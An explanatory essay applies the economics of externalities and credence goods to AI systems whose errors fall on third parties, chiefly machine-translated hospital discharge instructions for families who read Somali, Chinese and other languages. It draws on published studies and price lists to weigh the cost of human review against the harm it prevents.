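# When AI errors harm third parties instead of the buyer

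## Who buys the AI, who is harmed, and why the two differ

Organisations often buy AI systems whose mistakes hurt people outside the organisation. For example, when a child leaves hospital, the clinician writes the parents a page in English listing the medicines, the doses and the symptoms that mean they should return. If the parents read only Somali or Pashto, the clinician may paste the text into translation software and print the result, which the clinician cannot read. The parents then follow the translation at home.

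For *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services* (2025), Ficerai-Garland, Groves and colleagues interviewed 22 clinicians and 20 caregivers recruited through a large children's hospital in the eastern United States. One paediatrician first looks for a ready-made text in the hospital's records system. If there isn't one, the paediatrician uses Google Translate and hopes that an interpreter can confirm the printout is accurate.

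The developer is the firm that makes the AI system and sells access to it, such as Google or Microsoft. The buyer, which lawyers tend to call the "deployer", is the organisation that pays for the system and uses it, here the hospital. The third party is the person harmed by the output, who neither bought nor chose the system. Google Translate is free, so a hospital may spend only staff time on it, but the hospital still counts as the buyer because its staff decided to send out the page.

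*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Seattle Children's Hospital that gives some idea of what each party knows. Staff tried two Microsoft products on two discharge instructions in each of four languages and preferred one product. They then tried to improve it by training it on the hospital's own professionally translated leaflets (1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese). They could not do this for Somali, because the developer had not enabled extra training in that language. So the developer decided what the hospital could improve, the hospital decided what families would read, and the Somali-speaking families had no part in either decision. This happened even though the hospital was a careful buyer that ran a proper trial and published the poor results.

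The hospital wants the software because professional translation is slow. Martos and colleagues report that it usually takes several days, and 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances. Even the shorter wait is long for a family about to leave. If someone traces a patient's harm back to the translation, the hospital risks a return visit, a complaint or a lawsuit. The developer risks losing a customer, while the patient, who pays nothing for the software, risks taking the wrong dose.

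Clinicians do try to avoid dangerous uses of AI translation. *The patient-safety implications of AI-based communication with migrants in general practice* reviews studies in which they reported using Google Translate for "lower-stake interactions". These included taking a patient's medical history, although a diagnosis often depends on it. The clinician decides which conversations are low-stakes, but the patient could bear the harm if that judgment is wrong.

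When a firm uses AI to match its own invoices to its own payments and the software pays a supplier twice, the firm loses the money. Somebody will probably notice when the books fail to balance, and the firm can weigh the loss against the cost of a better system or a person to check the work. It may decide that a few double payments are cheaper than a clerk, which is sensible because the firm pays for both. If the wrong figures reach a lender or a tax office, however, the firm's errors also affect third parties. The hospital makes the same comparison, but it does not bear the full cost of its errors.

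### Externality, and why the patient cannot bargain

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the person deciding. The usual example is a factory that saves money by letting its smoke drift over the neighbours.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a market in which a single developer sells licences for an algorithm to N households. The algorithm may harm every household, whether or not it bought a licence. If u is the benefit of the algorithm, σ² the expected harm to any one person and f the cost of development, the developer's payoff when everybody buys is (u − σ²)N² − f. Society's payoff, leaving out a constant, is (u − (N + 1)σ²)N² − f. The two differ only in the weight on harm, because the developer counts only the harm to itself, while society also counts the harm to all N households.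 With a thousand households, the developer takes account of about a thousandth of the harm, so it releases a more novel and riskier algorithm than would be best for society.

In the paper, a household buys whenever its own benefit exceeds the price. It ignores harm when deciding, because one more licence makes no noticeable difference to the harm it suffers. Customers like this will not push the developer towards safety, however well informed they are.

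A hospital bears some of the harm from AI errors because the patients it harms are identifiable and may sue, and because its staff care what happens to them. Its share is more than a thousandth and less than all of the harm. Whether it has reason to pay for checking depends on how large that share is.

People harmed by an externality can sometimes negotiate a remedy. A factory's neighbours might pay it to stop at night, but they need to know about the smoke and reach the owner before it drifts over. A patient usually has neither that knowledge nor that access. The hospital chose its translation software long before the patient arrived, and the patient learns of it, if at all, when the translated page is printed. One Pashto-speaking caregiver told Ficerai-Garland and colleagues about taking a daughter with severe tooth pain to the doctor. No interpreter was available, so everything went through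 Google Translate: "That was our only option." A Mandarin speaker in the same study said of its output, "I cannot tell whether it's accurate or not." A family could in theory choose another hospital, but it would have to find out which one translates better, and losing a handful of Somali speakers would hardly affect a hospital's revenue.

A hospital that starts translating all its discharge instructions by machine may also help its patients a good deal and earn nothing from it. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, cite a finding that only 8 per cent of patients who preferred another language received their discharge instructions in it. For most of the rest, the alternative to machine translation was presumably instructions in English. Any remedy that makes machine translation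 more expensive has to account for the hospitals that would go back to English in response.

Sometimes the patient's family runs the software. A Spanish-speaking caregiver in the Pittsburgh interviews photographs the medicine instructions and relies on Google's translation for how much to give and how often. The family chose the tool and lives with the result, so nobody has shifted the harm onto someone else. Yet the caregiver may be no better placed to spot a wrong dose than the paediatrician with the printout. People who bear the harm have a reason to check the translation, but they still need someone who can read both languages.

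### Other systems of the same kind

Employers also buy software that ranks or rejects job applicants. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening tools turned him down more than a hundred times. He is suing Workday, and a federal court in California has allowed the case to proceed. Landlords buy scores that predict how an applicant will behave as a tenant. SafeRent, which sells such scores, settled a class action in 2024 for about $2.3 million after Mary Louis, a Massachusetts renter, lost an apartment over a low score. Police departments buy face matching software. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a match led police in Kentucky to jail Alain Vizcay Osorio over a cheque fraud at a bank, though he later showed he had not been there.

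In each case, complaints are a poor guide to how often the system errs. Rejected applicants never get to show what sort of employees they would have been, and rejected tenants never get the chance to pay the rent on time. Face matching does have a right answer, and Osorio had a way to prove it, but proof can take a long time. Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, reports that Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent six months in jail after software linked her to bank frauds. She says she had nothing to do with them and is suing. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* puts the number of wrongful arrests linked to the technology at over a dozen in recent years, but that count can't be turned into an error rate without the number of searches.

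Translation is much easier to measure than hiring because a professional can translate the same page, which allows a direct comparison that isn't possible for a rejected job application. Martos and colleagues took 34 discharge instructions that the Seattle hospital had issued, divided them into 148 sections, and had each one translated by software and by professionals. Other professional translators then scored both versions without knowing which was which. The same person scored both versions of each section, so a harsh grader would lower both scores. For each language, the study compares what the hospital would get from the software with what it would get by paying a professional.

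The method has weaknesses. Translators may recognise a machine's phrasing despite the blinding. Professionals also make mistakes, and the graders found errors that could affect care in 13 per cent of the professional Somali sections, compared with 92 per cent of the machine's. The scores measure the quality of the text but don't show what a parent did after reading it. In *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, a review of the recent literature, Briva-Iglesias (2026) complains that evaluations neglect this.

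### How the software translates, and what a reviewer adds

There are two kinds of translation software. A dedicated translation model is trained on a very large number of sentences paired with their translations. It converts the words of a new sentence into numbers that represent their meaning in context, then produces the translation piece by piece, choosing each piece as a likely continuation given the original and the translation so far. A general language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is trained on a much wider body of text to predict what comes next, and can translate, adjust the tone or simplify the wording when a user asks. Because of that flexibility, the people in charge of clinical computing in Seattle feared a general model would invent things and preferred a dedicated one. Dedicated systems may also invent things. According to Pulse's *GPs warned against relying on Google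 Translate amid lack of interpreters*, researchers at the University of Limerick found reports of Google Translate producing entirely fabricated text.

Both kinds choose likely words, so the output tends to read smoothly whether or not it is right, and neither checks whether the dose makes sense. Both also do worse in languages with less text to learn from, which is one reason Somali and Armenian translations are so much worse than Spanish ones. The worst errors can be short. Graders in Seattle gave the lowest possible score to a sentence that called a child's nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, a "test tube".

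In review, a person qualified in both languages checks the machine's draft against the original and corrects it. Translators call this post-editing and have worked this way for years. Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) measured what it adds in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation*. They translated 20 real discharge texts from a children's hospital into six languages in three ways: by ChatGPT-4o, by a professional, and by ChatGPT-4o with a professional's corrections. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers then rated the translations from 1 to 5.

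In Armenian, the raw machine translation averaged 2.4 for overall quality, the professional version 3.6 and the reviewed version 3.9. Across all six languages, raters preferred the reviewed version 46.5 per cent of the time and the purely professional one 28.4 per cent. Review took 7.1 minutes per text, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch.

The time saved by reviewing a machine draft depends on how much the reviewer has to correct. Armenian took 11.2 minutes to review and 13.0 to translate afresh, so the machine draft saved little time. The raw Somali output was among the worst, yet reviewers finished in 3.9 minutes, against 21.0 for a fresh translation, and their versions scored below the professional ones for completeness and fluency. Perhaps the drafts were easy to fix, but it seems at least as likely that the reviewers left too many errors in, which is a known hazard of correcting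 machine output.

The texts were also short, averaging about 75 words, while the median instruction in the Seattle study had 243. At the same pace, a 243-word instruction would take about 23 minutes to review and 55 minutes to translate. ChatGPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well need less correction, but the hospital would still choose on the patient's behalf.

So for most of these languages, a hospital that has a machine translation reviewed can get a page about as good as a professional's in less than half of the professional's time. It can also skip the review, save the remaining time, and leave the patient with any errors the machine made. We need to explain why those errors go unchecked when checking takes fairly little time, and which remedy would change that: making somebody pay for the harm, labelling the page as machine-translated, or requiring a qualified person to read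 it before it goes out.

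## When a buyer has reason to pay for checking

Once a hospital has run a discharge page through translation software, it can send the page out as it is or pay a qualified person to review it first. Let c be the cost of reviewing the document, D the fall in the chance of a harmful error that the review brings, and H the harm to the reader when such an error gets through. On average the review prevents D × H of harm. Counting everyone it affects, it is worth doing when

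D × H > c

The hospital pays all of c, but only a share s of the harm comes back to it as damages, lost business or lost reputation. So the hospital gains from the review only when

s × D × H > c

Put another way, s has to be larger than c / (D × H). If the hospital bore all the harm, s would be 1 and the two conditions would be the same. The lower s is, the more reviews the hospital has no financial reason to buy, even though they would do more good than they cost.

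Suppose that reviewing one passage costs $10 and that a potentially harmful error in it does $50 of harm on average. Both figures are invented. Many such errors do nothing, but a few put a child back in hospital. If we treat a professional translation as the check, we can calculate D for each language from the Seattle test. D is the gap between the software and the professionals in the share of passages with an error that could affect care. Martos and colleagues report the numbers needed.

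| Language | D | Harm prevented per passage | Smallest s at which the hospital would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somali | 0.79 | $39.50 | 0.25 |
| Chinese | 0.32 | $16 | 0.62 |
| Vietnamese | 0.27 | $13.50 | 0.74 |
| Spanish | 0 | $0 | none |

Review is worth its $10 cost in Somali, Chinese and Vietnamese. A hospital that bears 30 per cent of the harm would pay for it only in Somali, and one that bears 10 per cent would not pay for it in any language. The hospital's share, s, depends on things like how often patients sue and how much its staff care, which don't increase when the software is worse at a particular language. So s is much the same for Spanish and Somali pages, although the value of a review ranges from nothing to $39.50 depending on the language.

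The figure for Spanish is zero because the professionals made harmful errors as often as the software did, in 7 per cent of passages. Even a reviewer who caught every harmful error would prevent only $3.50 of harm per passage, and H would have to be about $150 for that review to be worth $10.

### How far to trust D

Using a professional translation as the check could overstate D, because a reviewer of a machine's draft may miss more errors. But the reviewed Somali texts that Brewster and colleagues tested scored about the same as the professional ones on the risk of clinical harm, the measure that matters here. So 0.79 is probably close to the true D for the software that the Seattle hospital tested.

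That estimate could be far off for other software. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency department instructions in Spanish, Chinese and Russian, and put the potential for clinical harm at 6 per cent or less. If a reviewer caught all of those errors, D would be at most 0.06 and a review would prevent at most $3 of harm, compared with $16 for Chinese from the Seattle figures. A review would then not be worth buying even in Chinese. The two teams used different software, texts and graders, and it's hard to say how much each contributed to the gap. Software has also improved since both tests. A hospital that wants to know its own D has to measure it for each language, and again when the developer changes the product.

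An error that changes the meaning may also do less damage than a grader expects. *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* reports a London trial in which Bengali- or Sylheti-speaking adults read a booklet about cancer drugs, translated either by machine or by a professional. The machine version had 11 errors that changed the meaning and the professional version had one, yet readers of both were equally likely to understand what the treatment was for. That is some evidence for a low H. But only 19 of the 121 participants understood the treatment's purpose, and with so few, the trial could hardly detect harm from the worse translation. The result also may not apply to a different sort of error, such as a wrong dose.

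### What translation and review cost

Public bodies publish what they pay for translation, which gives a fair idea of c. Washington State has one of the more detailed contracts, which runs from August 2025 to July 2028. Washington State Department of Enterprise Services' *Contract Summary* puts its value at about $5.6 million a year. State agencies can buy under it, as can nonprofits that receive government money, which might include a hospital. The contract sets maximum prices, which are adjusted each year from August 2026 using an official index.

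NWI Global charges 17 or 18 cents per English word for a purely human translation and 10 or 11 cents for a machine translation that a person has worked on, according to its *03824 Translation Services*. Most orders have a $24 minimum. Prisma International, in its own *03824 Translation Services*, charges 16 to 22 cents for human work on forms and leaflets and only 3 cents with a machine. For documents written for a particular client, the closest match to a discharge page, Prisma charges 19 cents either way.

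Prices elsewhere are similar or lower. The State of Maine's *Master Agreement* sets 13 cents a word for both Spanish and Somali. In South Carolina, Linguistica charges 8 cents for Spanish and 10 for Somali. The language firm Hanna IS (2025) charges 13 cents for medical text in Spanish and 16 in Somali, with a discount if the buyer allows AI.

Raw machine translation costs almost nothing. Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* lists the first 500,000 characters each month as free and the rest at $20 per million. The median Seattle instruction had 243 words, or roughly 1,500 characters, so the free allowance covers over 300 instructions of that length a month. Microsoft's *Azure Translator in Foundry Tools*, the service the Seattle hospital tested, is free for the first 2 million characters a month.

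| What the hospital buys | Price | Cost of a 243-word page |
|---|---|---|
| Raw machine translation, Google Cloud | $20 per million characters | about 3 cents |
| Machine and human, NWI Global | 10–11 cents a word | $24–27 |
| Machine and human, Prisma International | 3 cents a word, or 19 for client documents | $7 or $46 |
| Human, NWI Global | 17–18 cents a word | $41–44 |
| Human, Hanna IS | 13 cents (Spanish), 16 cents (Somali) | $32 or $39 |
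| Human, Linguistica | 8 cents (Spanish), 10 cents (Somali) | $19 or $24 |

A buyer can't tell from the price which languages need more checking. If the buyer allows AI, Hanna IS takes 46 per cent off Spanish, 37.5 per cent off Somali and 31.5 per cent off rarer languages, which is about six cents a word in each case. NWI Global takes seven cents a word off every language on ordinary orders. A buyer therefore saves about as much by letting a machine draft the Somali as the Spanish, though the Somali draft is likely to be far worse.

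A cheap check may also be less thorough. For a review of about 23 minutes, NWI Global's $24 works out to about $63 an hour and Prisma's $7 to about $19, and each firm has to cover its own costs out of that. A qualified medical translator seems unlikely to work carefully for what would be left of Prisma's $19. Proofreading prices vary even more. Prisma charges 1 or 2 cents a word, and NWI Global mostly charges 8 to 11. Cayuse Civil Services' *03824 Translation Services* lists 27 to 30 cents for most orders and up to 46 cents for one-day orders, apparently on legal documents. Hanna IS's *BuyBoard Product Price List* (2026), for a purchasing cooperative, lists hourly prices of $50 for machine translation into Spanish and $75 with human correction, though it is unclear what an hour of machine translation covers.

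This calculation assumes that a review costs $24 per page. In Seattle, 33 of the 34 machine-translated Somali instructions had at least one error that could affect care, compared with 11 of the professional ones, so D for a page is about 0.65. The review is worth buying if a flawed page does more than $37 of harm on average. One emergency visit costing $1,000 for every 27 flawed pages would be enough. A hospital that bears a tenth of the harm would have a financial reason to buy the review only if the average were above $370.

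Before translation software existed, a hospital could not get a page in Somali without paying someone who knew both languages to go through every line. Now it can buy the text for 3 cents without that person, so nearly all the cost of a good translation is the cost of checking. Cheap output also raises the number of pages to check. A hospital might discharge 100 patients a day who need another language and pay about $330 for professional translation for eight of them. Translating for all 100 by machine would cost about $3 without review and about $2,400 with every page reviewed. Review costs less per page than professional translation, but a hospital that wants to give all 100 a reviewed translation would still pay about seven times what it pays now.

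The hospital also pays in time, since the quickest ordinary order on the Washington price sheets takes a day.

### What can raise the buyer's share

In a hospital, the largest part of s is probably the conscience of the staff. Jessica Jue, a doctor at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, found that ChatGPT and Google Translate made up words in Somali, Amharic and Tigrinya, and recommends against using either unless a certified translator verifies the result. She also suggests going through the instructions with a qualified interpreter by phone or video, which a hospital with interpreters already on call could do without ordering a written review. But conscience only leads clinicians to check if they know the Somali is bad, and the next section explains why that is difficult. Concern for the patient can also be a reason to send the unchecked translation, if the only alternative is a page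 in English.

In other settings, conscience gives buyers less reason to pay for checking. A detective who runs a suspect's messages through translation software may be honest, but the detective's job is to build the case. An official who orders a sign for a railway station may never meet anyone who reads it in Vietnamese. Professional translators have a duty to be accurate and a reputation to lose if they aren't. Using software instead removes the translators and puts no equivalent duty in place.

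Reputation gives a buyer reason to pay for checking when people can see the mistakes and know who made them. A family sees one translated page, often has no way to compare it with the English, and can't tell whether the neighbours' page was any better. A defendant's low opinion of the police does the police very little harm. Public signs are a partial exception. Anyone who reads the language can post a photo of a mistake, and embarrassment may well lead the city to fix it, though this probably catches funny errors more reliably than dangerous ones.

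Repeat custom is an even weaker incentive. Defendants cannot choose another police force, and someone reading a sign isn't a customer of whoever put it up. Most American cities have enough Spanish-speaking patients for a hospital to notice if they leave, but the languages the software handles worst tend to have few speakers there. So if s varies with language, it is likely to be lowest where D is highest.

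A contract can move the cost of harm to somebody who is able to prevent it. *Contract No. 03824 for Translation Services* (2025), between the Washington State Department of Enterprise Services and NWI Global, requires the translation firm to cover any claims against the state that arise from the firm's negligence. That gives the firm, which employs people who can read the output, a reason to be careful. But the clause takes effect only when an injured person makes a claim, and it lowers the buyer's own s because the firm would be paying. If the buyer itself finds bad work, it is entitled to a correction or a refund. The refund for a discharge page is about $24, and the remedy may come long after the family has followed the instructions. To earn an extension, the supplier has to send in its insurance papers, fees and sales reports on time, but the conditions don't include accuracy. A clinician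 who uses free software has no translation firm to hold responsible.

A lawsuit can make the hospital pay for the harm, but the patient has to suspect the translation, keep the page, find someone to compare it with the English, show that the error caused the injury, and have lost enough to interest a lawyer. If one harmful error in 50 ended with the hospital paying for the whole loss, lawsuits would add only 0.02 to s, against the 0.25 needed for Somali in the example. Legal fees and bad publicity would add to that. A person who misses a train because of a badly translated sign has lost too little to sue. A defendant who shows that a translation was wrong may get the evidence thrown out, and the police lose something if the case collapses.

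### Bargaining over the harm, or putting a price on it

Economists have two classic answers to a harm that falls on outsiders. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if people can bargain freely and at no cost, they will agree on the arrangement that is best overall, whichever side the law favours. For the Somali passage, with s at 0.1, the $10 review would save the hospital $3.95 and the family $35.55. If the family paid $7 of the price and the hospital paid $3, both would be better off.

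Coase knew that bargaining usually takes considerable time, effort or money. A family that knew about the software and could reach whoever chose it would still have to negotiate in English or through an interpreter, and the problem arose because they had no interpreter. A suspect would have to bargain with the people trying to convict them. Thousands of people may read a sign, and each would do best to let the others pay for correcting it.

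Arthur Pigou proposed in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that the state should charge for the harm. With s at 0.1, the hospital already bears $5 of each $50, so a charge of $45 per harmful error would make it bear the full amount, and it would then review whenever society would want it to. But somebody would have to find the errors first. The state could instead charge for each unreviewed passage according to the average harm in that language, which would be $35.55 for Somali and nothing for Spanish. This requires knowing only whether a review took place and what rate to charge, but the Seattle figures and those of Kong and colleagues would lead to very different rates for Chinese. The developer has little reason to supply better figures. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer left to itself tests less for harm to others than society would want.

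### When the alternative is no translation

The comparison so far has been between reviewed and unreviewed translations, but the low figure cited by Wu and colleagues suggests that the real alternative is often a page in English. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, cites a finding that any language assistance improves understanding and adherence compared with makeshift efforts. It adds that human interpreters are often scarce, late or expensive.

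Translation also benefits outsiders. Suppose that having a passage in Somali instead of English is worth $60 before counting errors (also an invented figure), and that the hospital receives a tenth of the benefit and bears a tenth of the harm. On average, an unreviewed passage does $46 of harm and a reviewed one does $6.50.

| What the hospital sends | Gain to everyone, per passage | Gain to the hospital |
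|---|---|---|
| English only | $0 | $0 |
| Unreviewed Somali | $14 | $1.40 |
| Reviewed Somali | $43.50 | –$4.65 |

Without intervention, the hospital sends the unreviewed page. If a law forbids unreviewed pages, the hospital's best option is to go back to English, and $14 of benefit disappears. Making it pay for all the harm has the same result, because it would lose $40 on an unreviewed passage and $10.50 on a reviewed one. Pigou proposed subsidizing activities that benefit outsiders. Here, a subsidy of $5 a passage towards the review, together with the ban, would be just enough to get the reviewed page to the family. A legal duty to provide a translation could also do this, by ruling out the English page.

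A compulsory review would do more damage in Spanish. On the same assumptions, the unreviewed passage is worth $56.50 to everyone and the review adds nothing, but the hospital would still stop translating to avoid the $10 cost of the review. Brewster and colleagues suggest allowing unreviewed translation for low-risk tasks such as scheduling appointments, and only in languages where the software has passed rigorous tests. H and D are both small in those cases.

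The result for Somali depends heavily on the $60 benefit, for which the evidence is much thinner than for the errors. If a Somali page were worth only $40 more than an English one, the unreviewed version would do more harm than good, and stopping it would help the family even if nothing replaced it. Going back to English would not always spare the family the errors, because some caregivers already photograph English instructions and put them through Google Translate at home. They would get much the same mistakes, and the hospital would bear even less of the harm.

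## Why neither the buyer nor the reader sees the error

A hospital can weigh the cost of a review against the harm it prevents only if it has some idea how often its translations are wrong. If a law made the hospital pay for every injury a bad translation caused (s = 1), it would want to catch the errors. But the clinician reads the English page and the parents read the Somali one, and catching an error takes someone who can read both.

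### Where the complaint gets lost

Most sellers hear about faulty goods from their customers. If a clinic's thermometers read two degrees low, a nurse will probably notice and send them back. A wrong dose on a translated page is much harder to trace. When the child gets worse and the parents return, the doctor finds the correct English instructions in the record and may well conclude that the family misunderstood them or that the illness has progressed. The parents followed their page exactly and have no reason to think it differed from the English.

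Readers who suspect an error in their discharge page need an interpreter, or the same software, to complain. The hospital can then correct that one page. Correcting a printed leaflet fixes it for every later reader, but the software writes each discharge page from scratch and may repeat the mistake. The hospital can't change the software, and the developer won't know about the error unless somebody reports it.

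Families do catch some errors. For *Understanding language barriers within patient portals*, Tse, Squires and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 Spanish-speaking caregivers of children with chronic conditions, 14 of whom used translation software to read text in their child's online records. One caregiver read a translation suggesting that their son had a very serious liver problem, looked for more information, and worked out that the software had made a mistake. The caregiver looked because the news was frightening, and would have had no reason to if the error had made a serious finding sound mild.

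In conversation, people can correct a translation mistake within seconds, but nobody from the hospital is watching when a family reads a discharge page at home. *Using Voice-to-Voice Machine Translation to Overcome Language Barriers in Clinical Communication* (Hudelson and Chappuis, 2024) describes a trial at Geneva's university hospitals in which 14 health professionals used translation apps in 60 consultations. Speakers tended to watch the listener's face while the app produced the translation, and they rephrased when a furrowed brow or a laugh showed that something had gone wrong. With the main app, the professionals thought both sides had understood each other in 28 of 34 consultations in European languages, but in only 6 of 18 in languages such as Arabic, Tamil and Turkish. They knew when a consultation had gone badly, however, and could call an interpreter.

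Even in conversation, a listener reacts only to a translation that sounds wrong, so a plausible but incorrect dose would go unnoticed. In a legal dispute, one side may have a reason to compare the translation with the original later, as when a defendant in Kansas challenged a car search that an officer had requested through Google Translate. Patients have no opposing side to make that comparison.

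### A good that nobody can judge

A shopper can judge a shirt before paying for it and a meal after eating it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni pointed out in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) that some qualities stay hidden even after use. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased. Economists call goods with such hidden qualities credence goods.

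The usual worry is that the seller knows more than the buyer and takes advantage, as when a garage replaces a working part. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), a review of such markets, Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer showed that competition can still produce good results if, among other conditions, either the customer can verify which service the seller performed or the seller is liable for work that doesn't solve the problem.

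Machine translation is a harder case than car repair. A driver whose car still won't start knows that the repair failed, but a hospital that hands out a badly translated page usually notices nothing wrong. The seller doesn't know either. A human translator knows when they have rushed a job, but nobody at Google reads the page. So there may be nobody who knows about the error and can be questioned or held accountable.

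The hospital can still find out how good the software is on average by paying for a test like the one in Seattle. The test would show how risky Somali pages are in general but not which of tomorrow's pages will be wrong. The hospital can also buy something its staff can verify. Even if they can't read Somali, they can confirm that a qualified translator has signed the page.

### Smooth sentences with the wrong meaning

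Evaluators often score translations for fluency (how natural the text sounds) and adequacy (how much of the original meaning survives). A reader with only the translation can judge fluency but not adequacy.

Readers therefore tend to treat a smooth sentence as an accurate one. In the London trial of cancer-drug booklets, readers rated the machine's version as clear as the professional's, although it had many more errors of meaning. If software becomes fluent faster than it becomes accurate, readers lose a warning sign while many of the errors remain.

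Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, give examples from Amharic and Tigrinya, which are spoken mainly in Ethiopia and Eritrea. They put 500 English sentences for each language through Google Translate, half from public health documents and half from hospital discharge notes. Some of the results were absurd. One Amharic translation read "cut off breasts" where the English described weaning the patient off a medicine, though a reader would at least know that something was wrong.

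Other errors produced sentences that still made sense. "Strict non-weight bearing" lost its negation and became an instruction to put weight on the limb. In Tigrinya, "diarrhea" became vomiting and "fever" became coughing. Another translation changed the weight limit above which the patient should call the doctor from 5 pounds to 5 kilograms, more than twice as much. The team chose sentences to bring out many kinds of error, so its results don't show how often an ordinary page contains errors. But they do show that readers have no reason to question some of the most dangerous mistakes.

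*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested what readers notice. The researchers asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C., to help an imaginary Spanish speaker find something she had lost there. Each visitor saw four of her messages in Spanish with English translations, rated each translation, and chose which of two pictures matched the place she described. The first and last translations were correct and the middle two contained errors. For some visitors, the errors made the English clumsy but still pointed to the right picture. Others got smooth English with the wrong meaning. In one message, the woman wrote that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which described a decorated floor. The translation used "write" instead of "step on", which pointed to a wall of sticky notes.

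Visitors with strong Spanish noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed the clumsy sentences but not the wrong meanings. Those with no Spanish showed no sign of noticing either, although other English speakers had spotted the clumsy sentences when the team tested its materials. Only 63 visitors knew no Spanish, and the design spread them across three types of error, so the study is weak evidence that such readers miss clumsy English. The evidence that they miss wrong meanings is stronger because the 353 visitors with some Spanish missed them too.

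People who could not judge a translation often relied on it anyway. Xiao and colleagues report that they had no way to assess it and nothing else to go on, and did not necessarily believe it was correct. After each choice, the researchers told visitors whether they had picked the right picture, and people who had felt the effect of an error reconsidered whether they would use the software again. Feedback seems to make users more careful, but a family with a translated discharge page rarely gets any.

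### What doctors catch, and with what help

A clinician who can't read the translation can try back-translation, which means translating it back into English with the same software and comparing the result with the original. The clinician can also use a quality estimate, a score from a separate program that compares the translation with the original and predicts how good it is.

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two aids. The researchers took 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions, favouring difficult ones, and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians judged whether each translation kept the meaning and how much harm it could do. Then 65 physicians who knew no Chinese decided whether they would give each translation to a patient, first without help and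 then with one of the aids.

The figures below are the shares of physicians who made the right decision about some of these sentences.

| Subject of the sentence | Possible harm | With back-translation | With quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
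| Cause of a faint | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Not drinking or driving on a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Back-translation was clearly better at exposing the dangerous errors. But the researchers also gave each physician an overall score, adding points for confident right decisions and subtracting them for confident wrong ones. The average rose only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation, but from 11.2 to 19.6 with the quality estimate, because that group did better on the sentences that had been translated well. Rejecting a good translation can also harm the patient, who may then get only the English.

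The physicians rated their confidence in the quality estimate at 2.6 out of 5, against 1.6 for back-translation. A hospital that asked its doctors to choose between the two would probably have picked the one that let more dangerous sentences through. The experiment was small and covered a single language. The physicians were also told to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient, which may have made them more willing to hand over a doubtful sentence.

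Back-translation can miss an error when the second translation reverses it. In tests by Nigatu and colleagues, Google Translate consistently turned "antibiotic" into the Tigrinya for "insecticide". If the software also turned that Tigrinya word back into "antibiotic", the English would look correct. The second translation can also add errors, which would make a good first translation look bad. *Beyond translation* cites a finding that back-translation kept only 36 to 76 per cent of the original meaning in some non-European languages, but that figure doesn't separate what was lost in the first translation from what was lost in the second.

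Back-translation may also reassure people too much. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people used it while booking a hotel room in a language they didn't speak. It made them much more confident in the translations without improving them.

A more structured aid seems to work better. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to give a neighbour. Each person judged 20 sentences, first unaided and then with one of four aids. Two aids assessed the translation, one by highlighting suspected errors in colour and the other with a short explanation of its quality from a language model. The other two left the judgment to the person. One was a plain back-translation into English, and the other was a table of questions about the English text, each answered once from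 the original and once from the back-translation. For a dosing instruction, the table might list the question "How many tablets should I take?" with the answers "two" and "ten" side by side.

Every aid except the highlights improved people's decisions, and the question table helped most. People given a verdict changed their minds more often, but they also switched more often from a right answer to a wrong one. Even with help, people were better at recognising good translations than at spotting bad ones. The study used artificial errors and Spanish, which many Americans partly know, so the aids might be less useful to a clinician sending out a page in Somali.

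Checking this way also takes time. The whole task took a median of 15 minutes, or at most 45 seconds a sentence. At that speed, a discharge page of 15 sentences would take about 11 minutes, roughly half the time a qualified reviewer would need. The clinician's time probably costs more than the reviewer's, and the clinician still can't correct any error they find.

### How often staff send text that nobody has checked

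*Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* (Vieira, 2024) reports an early 2024 survey of 2,520 British professionals in health and social care, law, the emergency services and the police. A third had used machine translation at work. Of those, 78 per cent had used it with the public, and 15 per cent to publish or distribute information. Google Translate was by far the most common tool, and 58 per cent had used a personal device, which may leave the employer with no record of what the software produced.

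Users most often needed to translate English into Polish, but only six of the 829 spoke Polish as a first language. About half typically combined the software with another aid, such as web searches or printed pictures. Just under a third of all users brought in another person who spoke the language, and that person wasn't necessarily fluent or familiar with medical terms.

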